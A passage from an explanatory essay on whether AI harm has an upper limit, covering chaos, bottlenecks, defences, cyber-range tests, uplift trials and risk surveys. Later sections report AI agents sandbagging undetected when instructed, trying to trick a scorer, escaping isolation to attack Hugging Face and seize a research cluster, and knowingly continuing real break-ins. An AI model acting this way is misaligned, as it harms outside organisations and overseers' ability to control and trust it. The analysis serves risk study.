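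The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason why the limit should fall at the human level. In 1980, people might have thought professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified amateurs who did better, and later teams and statistical methods did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant the limit was a fixed number. They say better polling and training reduce the error, and AI research may help too, but they think a good team with simple tools can reach nearly all the accuracy that the data available at the time allow.

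This disagreement can at least be tested. Language models already forecast better than the typical member of the public and have been closing in on the best human forecasters. In experiments, they have also been better than people at changing opinions, though changing someone's opinion is easier than getting them to do something that harms them. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection to a test in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since that bonus was the most they could lose.

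Physics sets a firmer limit on prediction. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) base this limit on *chaos*, the tendency of some systems to magnify small uncertainties exponentially. Even an AI with unlimited computing power would have to predict such a system from imperfect measurements.

A toy example shows how quickly the error grows. Take a number between 0 and 1 and, once a day, multiply it by ten and drop the part before the decimal point. Suppose today's true value is 0.271828459, but our instrument shows only six decimal places, so we start the forecast from 0.271828.

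| Day | True value | Forecast | Error (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.271828459 | 0.271828 | 0.0000005 |
| 2 | 0.1828459 | 0.1828 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 0.28459 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.459 | 0 | 0.5 |

By day 6 the forecast is useless, even though we know the rule exactly and it involves no chance. An instrument ten times more precise would show a seventh decimal place and extend the forecast by one day. To forecast a month ahead, we would need about 30 decimal places, and nobody has ever measured a physical quantity that precisely.

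More generally, until the error is as large as the range of possible values,

error after t days = error today × g^t

where g is the factor by which the error grows each day. It is 10 in the example, and smaller for the weather. If weather errors doubled every day, an error of 0.01 °C today would become about 10 °C in ten days. A forecast for day 20 would need starting measurements 1,000 times more precise, and one for day 30 would need them a million times more precise. In practice, Heninger and Johnson report, simulations of the weather become worse after about ten days than a guess based on what is normal for the place and season. Better instruments would help for a while, but quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos eventually magnifies that too.

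Chaos in the brain may make human behavior partly unpredictable. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but it is not known whether the brain as a whole magnifies atomic uncertainty enough to change what someone does. If it does, even a superhuman AI couldn't always predict how a person would respond to a message, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder.

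### Steering without a long forecast

Several commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post reply that an agent in the world doesn't need long forecasts, because it can watch what happens and correct course. One mentions pinball, where nobody can predict the ball's position after a dozen bounces, but a good player keeps it within reach of the flippers.

Chaos can even make steering easier, because it magnifies a deliberate nudge as much as an error. In the toy example, suppose someone with the same six-digit instrument can add up to 0.00001 to today's value. After five days the nudge has grown 100,000 times, enough to move the value anywhere between 0 and 1, while the measuring error has grown to at most 0.1. That person can therefore choose roughly where the value will be in five days, then measure it and nudge it again.

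Another commenter points out that a chaotic system stops following an agent's plan once the agent loses contact with it, and suggests that someone under an AI's influence might recover just by spending time in the wilderness. Defenders who constantly monitor a system may also be able to cancel an attacker's small nudges, even if they are much less intelligent than the attacker, unless the attacker can disable them first.

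A lot of harm can be done without forecasting or precise control. Prison walls hold prisoners even though the guards can't predict what the prisoners will be thinking next week. An explosion kills people nearby whether or not anyone predicted what they would be doing there.

Chaos is the best established limit in this section, because it follows from mathematics and measurement and doesn't depend on how cautious people are. It limits how far ahead an AI can predict, so a plan is less likely to work if it needs a long series of events to happen exactly as predicted. Chaos would put an upper limit on harm only if every way of causing great harm needed a long forecast, and nuclear war doesn't need one.

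### Experiments and factories

An AI's reasoning is limited by the information it has, and some information has to come from experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will often need to experiment on people or organisations to extend human knowledge, in areas from drug testing to economic policy. They expect societies to refuse to let the number of these experiments grow quickly, which would limit how fast AI can learn.

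AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the decades that self-driving cars took must reflect how much data today's AI needs to learn something, rather than a law of nature. Later systems might need less data than people do. This is a good reply where the information already exists and the AI only has to learn from it faster, but it is much weaker where nobody has the information yet. For example, it takes five years to test directly what a new drug does to people after five years.

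Suppose a research project takes ten years, eight of them spent thinking and two waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast does the eight years of thinking in about seven hours, but the project still takes two years, so it is only five times faster overall. The general formula is

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

where w is the share of the time spent waiting and s is how much faster the AI thinks. However large s becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/w, which is 5 if waiting takes a fifth of the time and 2 if it takes half. The AI might reduce w by running experiments side by side or designing them so well that it needs fewer, so these figures aren't fixed. In the wartime atomic bomb project, for example, the scientists tested the plutonium design only once before the United States used it, and never tested the uranium design at all.

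The Manhattan Project also shows how much of the work can be manufacturing. About four-fifths of its money went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced uranium-235 and plutonium, and only about 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Better designers could have saved some time, but they would still have needed the material. AI Futures Project, which otherwise expects AI to spread very fast, concedes that building robots and refitting factories involves more barriers, though it doubts that they are insurmountable. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a biological attack also depends on getting materials and equipment, and on practical know-how that people rarely write down.

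For disease, though, difficulty in manufacturing protects people mainly before the first successful release. After that, the disease makes its own copies, so its spread doesn't depend on how much the attacker can produce. If each infected person infects three others, the twentieth round of infection alone would produce about 3.5 billion new cases. This overstates the spread, because real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home.

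The need to experiment and build mostly delays harm. It can cap the harm from weapons that must be made one at a time, but only over a given period, because factories can keep producing and an AI could build more factories. Researchers could check how much this need slows an AI down by timing the slow steps in fields where AI already does much of the design work. If AI produces designs many times faster but finished products arrive only slightly sooner, experiments and construction are still limiting the pace.

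### Defenders with better tools

A superhuman AI would face people and other AI systems with better tools than they have today. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI often helps defenders more than attackers, and they cite a precedent in computer security. For years, programs called fuzzers have found software flaws by feeding in far more unusual inputs than an unaided person could try. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems.

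In the early years of the internet, attackers had the upper hand for a time, and 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk because these are poorly defended now.

AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary defences are useful against AI that is about as capable as people, but not against far more capable AI. It borrows the computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will keep out every attacker except Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which nothing will keep out. This is an exaggeration, since even the best intelligence services have limited staff and sometimes fail. But a defence's success against ordinary criminals is weak evidence that it would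 work against a superhuman AI.

Defenders can also improve a great deal and still suffer more successful attacks. If attackers make 1,000 attempts and defenders stop 99% of them, 10 succeed. Suppose AI then lets attackers make a million attempts, while better tools let defenders stop 99.9%. Now 1,000 succeed, 100 times as many as before, even though the success rate is a tenth of what it was.

Other defences limit how much damage a successful attack can do. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the curbs on trading that followed the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. American exchanges now stop trading for the rest of the day if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls by 20%. This roughly limits how far the market can fall in one day, whatever the cause and however clever any attacker is. The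 market can still fall again the next day, and the limit works only as long as people control the exchanges.

Separate power grids provide the same kind of protection. An attacker who shuts down one grid does not shut down the others, unless they all depend on the same faulty software or on one another.

Defences that contain damage can set an upper limit on the harm to one system, while defences that stop attacks only make harm less likely. To show that the limit holds, engineers would need to let the most capable AI available attack a realistic copy of the system, including the device meant to contain the damage. A failed attack would be some evidence, but a later, more capable AI might still succeed. The evidence would be much stronger if the containment were physical, such as two grids with no connection between them.

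### Which limits could support a number

The laws of physics would bind a superhuman AI, and some of the limits they set can be calculated. For example, sunlight brings the Earth several thousand times as much energy as humanity uses. But a limit that high doesn't help bound the worst harm, because killing people takes very little energy. A virus can kill someone using the energy in that person's own cells. The laws of physics therefore don't rule out the death of everyone alive.

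Limits on access could put a useful upper bound on the harm a single AI system can do. If a bank lets an AI move at most £1,000 a day, the AI can lose the bank at most £365,000 a year through those payments. This figure holds as long as a separate system enforces the limit and the AI can't change that system, open other accounts or talk an employee into raising the limit. Under those conditions, the figure stays the same even if the AI becomes more capable, because its power to move money hasn't increased.

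Manufacturing could support a number for one type of weapon over a stated period:

most deaths = weapons made per day × days × most deaths per weapon

Suppose an AI seized factories that make 1,000 armed drones a day, and each drone could kill at most one person. New drones could kill at most 365,000 people in the first year and 3.65 million over ten years at the same rate. If the AI doubled production every year, the ten-year limit would be about 373 million, so a reliable bound on deaths requires a reliable limit on new factories.

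Slow adoption and the difficulty of predicting chaotic systems don't put a numerical limit on the worst harm, because someone could adopt the AI recklessly, and a harmful plan might not need a long forecast.

A defender of an upper limit could therefore make claims like the one about drones and support each figure with evidence. But these claims wouldn't establish a limit for a superhuman general AI, because they would leave out any means of harm the AI invented.

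## What the behaviour of current systems adds

No superhuman general AI exists today, so nobody can measure the harm one would do. The best available evidence comes from weaker systems. In 2026 researchers tested how well AI could attack computer networks, published a laboratory trial of how much it helps novices, and investigated several cases in which AI systems broke into real organisations.

### What passing or failing a test shows

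Passing a test shows that an AI model can do at least what the test required, but failing doesn't set an upper limit on what AI can do, even for the model that failed. Similarly, a weightlifter who fails to lift 120 kg might manage it on another day, and a stronger lifter might find it easy.

A model can fail a test by chance even if it is capable of the task. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, since 0.8^10 ≈ 0.11. Testers also limit how long a model can work, and a model that failed might have succeeded with more time. A model could also fail on purpose. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that when it instructed the model to do badly in tests without being caught, its monitors didn't detect that the model was doing so. OpenAI found this only when it pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it isn't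 evidence that Astra deliberately fails tests unprompted.

When a model fails a test, that is even weaker evidence about what later models can do. A pass proves only that the model has the ability under test conditions, which may be easier than conditions in the real world.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, is weakly defended and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

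In April, Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model had got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck, but the Cooling Tower result showed that the April failure was not a lasting limit.

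AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than half GPT-6 Astra's time and cost, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

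GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it was tested on this network, but the next generation of models was able to break in. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol might have wrongly concluded that AI could not break into a network like this one.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. That seems right for the models' skill on this range, but they might achieve less against a real company. According to Help Net Security, the test was easier because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, nobody was on duty to respond to the attack, and a wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the range, said the result does not prove that AI can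 reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

These tests measure skill, and estimating harm from skill requires further assumptions. An AI with control of a network could do nothing, copy some files or shut down a hospital, depending on the network and what the AI was trying to do.

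When a model gets full marks on a test, the result also shows only that the model's limit is beyond what the test covers. In February, AISI used a separate set of shorter tasks to estimate that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. By May, it could no longer use these tasks to measure the newest models well. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six tasks of eight hours or more, even though AISI had restricted how much text the model could process.

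### Which danger thresholds the developers say they have reached

AI companies set thresholds of dangerous ability in advance and promise stronger precautions once a model reaches them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
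- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI based this partly on Astra's perfect score in a public test. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is strong evidence that Astra has the ability, though OpenAI both ran the tests and judged the results.

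The threshold describes what a model can do without estimating how much damage would follow. But OpenAI says that a model this capable could do severe harm, either through misuse or by taking unauthorised actions itself.

In July, Anthropic said it was treating Claude Opus 5 as able to help make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not as having reached the next threshold. It also judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff and had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. That finding matters for an upper limit on harm, since a system that could do the research might invent worse weapons. But it covers one model, which Anthropic did not consider its most capable, and it can't show what a superhuman general AI could do.

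On 1 September, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released. It also said that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about risk. Those incidents were about how the models used their abilities, which a capability threshold does not measure.

### How much AI helped novices in a laboratory

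The most careful evidence on misuse comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of the time, with their safety filters off.

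Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial can't show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The people with AI did get further through the procedures, reaching 21 of the 22 monitored steps more often than those without it.

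Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that interval is the closest this evidence comes to an upper limit. But it limits the average help that mid-2025 models gave to novices, not the harm that someone could do with a virus. That help affects how many people could start an outbreak, while the number of deaths depends mainly on the disease and on how people respond to it.

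The results may also not hold for other users or later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. They suggest that experts can use AI better than novices because experts can tell when its advice is wrong. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adds that studies this thorough often don't fit into AI companies' release schedules. The models in this trial were at least six months old when it came out in February 2026.

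AI helped novices far more when the work was all on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The two studies used different tasks, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But together they suggest that novices in the laboratory struggled more with practical skills, and with getting good answers out of the models, than with a lack of information.

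Even a large uplift would not necessarily increase the danger by the same factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This forecast does not cover how bad the outbreak would be.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

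In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an AI has to exploit a weakness in software. There were 198 problems that none of the company's models had ever solved, and some of these turned out to be impossible. OpenAI meant each *agent*, a running copy of a model with a task to do, to work alone and without the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had managed to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Some agents joined the attack even after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

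Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found the answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for the company's messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Over the following week, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI became aware of the problem on 19 July, about a week after the main attack, and says its products and customers' data were unaffected. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that anyone was physically hurt.

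METR's numbers are approximate. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report.

### Three more organisations, and the harm nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models broke into real organisations, three in total. Anthropic had instructed the models to break into a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access.

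The most serious harm came from four runs of Claude Opus 4.7, which took login details from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Mythos 5 published harmful software that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application.

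The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The research model, which was the newest, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that it can't be confident from three isolated incidents.

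Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the same rate held for ordinary use, a million runs would include about 43 break-ins. The rate probably wouldn't hold, because these runs were hacking exercises and most users want something else. But a behaviour that is very unlikely in any one run can still happen often when a system runs millions of times.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, the earliest of which was in April. Without the review, these break-ins might never have appeared in any count of the harm done by AI. Gun deaths are hard to overlook, but the record of harm from AI could be missing many cases like these.

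AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) also reports that agents in one of its tests took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened security before resuming most evaluations.

People have also deliberately used AI in attacks. Engadget reported in December that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. The article doesn't explain how much the attackers depended on AI, so we can learn little from this case about how far AI increases what attackers can do.

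### What the incidents mean for the comparison with weapons

Most people measure the harm done by weapons in deaths, and by that measure the harm from the July incidents is tiny. They caused no known deaths, while one man with guns killed 69 people on Utøya. The agents also showed no sign of wanting to hurt anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models.

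There are signs that developers can reduce this behaviour. OpenAI built a test in which a model facing very hard problems could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Sceptics also point out, as Epoch AI notes, that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview on many cybersecurity tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a good argument against predictions of immediate disaster but a weak one for an upper limit on harm, because a few months without a catastrophe are a poor guide to the worst that could happen.

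One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Whether it is the last is a guess, but the attack counts against the first premise of the weapon argument, that AI does only what people do with it. A dropped gun can go off by accident, but it can't pick a target its owner never mentioned or get hundreds of other guns to take part.

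The lack of malice also does not make the agents safe. They put Hugging Face in danger because they expected to find something useful there, and the damage depended largely on what its servers held. Agents looking for clues in a hospital's systems could hurt people without intending to.

A defender of the weapon argument can reply that people were still responsible. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards, gave them some impossible tasks, and resumed testing without understanding the earlier warning signs. Anthropic and its partner left a connection open. These facts support a weaker premise, that harm from AI always begins with something people did. But we can't use that premise to work out how large the harm can get, because the people who made these mistakes didn't choose what the agents did next.

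## Deciding what to do when no upper limit is established

Governments and companies have to decide how much to spend on making AI safe, and whether to let developers carry on as they are, even though nobody has shown how bad the worst case could be. For decisions like this, economists and engineers often use *expected loss*:

expected loss = probability of the disaster × harm if it happens

### How much difference a limit would make

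Suppose an AI disaster could kill at most five billion people, about as many as would go without food after a full-scale nuclear war, according to the famine model. Suppose instead that it could kill all 8.2 billion people alive. The table gives the expected deaths in each case for two probabilities of the worst outcome.

| Chance of the worst case | It kills 5 billion | It kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
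| 0.1% | 5 million | 8.2 million |
| 10% | 500 million | 820 million |

Counting only people now alive, raising the worst case from five billion deaths to everyone's death multiplies the expected loss by about 1.6, while raising the probability from 0.1% to 10% multiplies it by 100. The expected loss therefore depends much more on how likely the disaster is than on whether three billion people would survive it.

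Proving an upper limit on the harm from AI would help far more in deciding what to do if the limit were low. If an AI could kill at most 69 people, the number the gunman on Utøya killed, even a certain disaster would kill fewer people than guns do worldwide in a day, and a ban on advanced AI would be hard to justify. Proving that an AI could do no more harm than nuclear weapons would help very little, because a 10% chance of five billion deaths is reason enough to act.

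To judge a safety measure, we also need to know how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe. A measure that cut the probability from 10% to 9.9% would save 8.2 million lives on average if the AI could kill everyone, and 5 million if it could kill five billion people. Almost any measure worth taking in the first case would also be worth taking in the second.

### Counting future generations

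Extinction would also prevent all later births. About 130 million babies are born each year. If we assume a steady 100 million a year for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted, then

loss from extinction = 8.2 billion + 0.1 billion × years lost

If humanity would have lasted another 100 years, the loss is 18.2 billion lives, or 3.6 times the five billion in the other case. If it would have lasted another million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species survives, the loss is about 100 trillion lives, or 20,000 times as many. The size of the worst case then matters far more than a hundredfold change in probability. The two matter equally if humanity would have lasted about another 4,900 years, because the loss is then 100 times the five billion.

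ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes this kind of case for preventing extinction. It draws on *longtermism*, the view that we should give great moral weight to the distant future. Many people reject the calculation because they think failing to create someone harms nobody, so they would leave the figure of 1.6 unchanged.

Even for someone who accepts the calculation, 20,000 is probably too high, because it assumes that humanity would fully recover from five billion deaths. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that a nuclear war would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. If there were a 1% chance that humanity never recovered and soon died out, the smaller disaster would cost 1% of 100 trillion lives on average, or a trillion. Extinction would then be about 100 times as bad, not 20,000 times. (None of these figures includes futures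 worse than extinction, which would add to the loss.)

### Who gives which probability

The most widely reported estimate of autumn 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher who backed Jacob Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* stresses that this was his personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which leaves about four years rather than ten.

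Alex Turner, who used to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gave a figure of one in three at a conference in New Delhi, but reports differ on what it covered. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* gives it as the chance that AI will kill humanity, and quotes him as adding, "It depends on what we do next." NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports that it covered extinction or "a catastrophic derailment of civilisation", and that he called it an intuitive assessment, not the output of a model. If the second account is right, his estimate for extinction alone could be much lower than one in three.

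In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, without setting a deadline. The 1,321 researchers who answered this question gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

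The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Using the mean instead of the median in an expected-loss calculation triples the result. Someone who gives every respondent's opinion equal weight should use the mean.

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran it again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the same question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. When the researchers combined this question with two variants, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, and 26% gave at least 25%.

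In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The answers are easier to use here because the question was about deaths. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

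| Catastrophe happens by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Ten per cent of today's world population is 820 million people. A 10% chance of at least that many deaths means at least 82 million expected deaths, and a 2% chance means at least 16 million.

The experts' median forecast was a 62% chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by the end of 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, put the chance at 70%, and members of the public put it at 35%. Some forecasters thought the larger catastrophe was less likely partly because they expected warning events to lead governments to impose protective rules first.

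### Reasons to distrust these numbers

Named experts' estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI differ by a factor of about 10,000. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from less than 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that some of these people mean extinction by "doom", while others include a permanent loss of human power.

Results also depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to come and partly to changes in the question.

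Even expert panels can disagree sharply. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. If current practices continued, they gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than

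1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

The Forecasting Research Institute's 272 experts put the chance of a $100 billion loss or just 50 deaths by 2031 at no more than one in four. The risks are not independent, and the experts also considered slow harms such as unemployment, which can easily cost $100 billion. But these differences show how much an answer can depend on how people ask the question.

People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results on a forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter objected that only about 15% of the researchers had responded and that unconcerned researchers might never have opened the survey. The commenter acknowledged that the survey team had taken steps to reduce this bias. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

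The next round's response rate was even lower, at 10% of 19,874 invitations. About 760 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. Depending on what everyone else thinks, the share of invited researchers who would agree could be anywhere from about 4% to 96%. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences the survey sampled from.

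Those researchers know the most about the newest systems, but their employers might profit from making the technology sound powerful. The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the warnings might reflect marketing as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Marketing seems a poor explanation for warnings from former employees who want governments to restrain the companies. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former staff of three leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts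 and admits that they are not representative.

A chatbot doesn't provide an independent opinion either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question from the 2023 survey of researchers to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating a rough average of what people have written, including published surveys. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that 10% is right.

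Vermeer, who led the RAND study, writes in Scientific American that he doubts such forecasts are much use for making policy. His team's study gives a better idea of the obstacles to extinction, but it doesn't replace a probability. A minister who reads that extinction would be "very hard" for an AI to cause still has to decide whether that means one chance in ten or one in a million.

Policymakers can sensibly use the surveys to check whether a decision would still be right if the estimates were badly wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's lower figure for 2100 is a 2% chance of at least 820 million deaths. Even if that probability is ten times too high, the expected loss is at least 1.6 million deaths. That would justify a lot of safety research, but perhaps not giving up AI's benefits for decades.

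### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If the possible loss is large enough, a tiny probability can seem to justify anything. Philosophers illustrate this with *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magical powers to kill 100 trillion people if you refuse. If you put the chance that he can do this at one in a trillion, the expected loss is 100 lives, so minimizing expected loss means handing over the wallet. By the same reasoning, you should give in to any threat, however implausible, as long as the stranger names a big enough number.

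Critics of longtermism worry that arguments about AI work in the same way, and some could. Someone who counts 100 trillion future lives can make a one in a billion chance of extinction look as bad as 100,000 certain deaths. With numbers like these, a small change in an invented probability can reverse the conclusion. The same reasoning can also support not slowing AI down, since there is some tiny chance that a slowdown would prevent AI from one day saving humanity from an asteroid or a plague.

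Most published estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone are not tiny, and the case for acting doesn't depend on counting future generations. Even a 0.01% chance, the top of the range given for LeCun, means an expected loss of 820,000 people now alive, more than three times the number that guns kill in a year, though his real estimate may be far lower. We can test whether an argument resembles Pascal's mugging by counting only people alive today, treating any chance below one in a million as zero, and checking whether the proposed policy still looks worthwhile.

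### Laws and company rules that start from a minimum

Lawmakers and AI companies choose an amount of harm that is bad enough to require precautions, and ask whether an AI could cause at least that much. They can do this without knowing the worst case.

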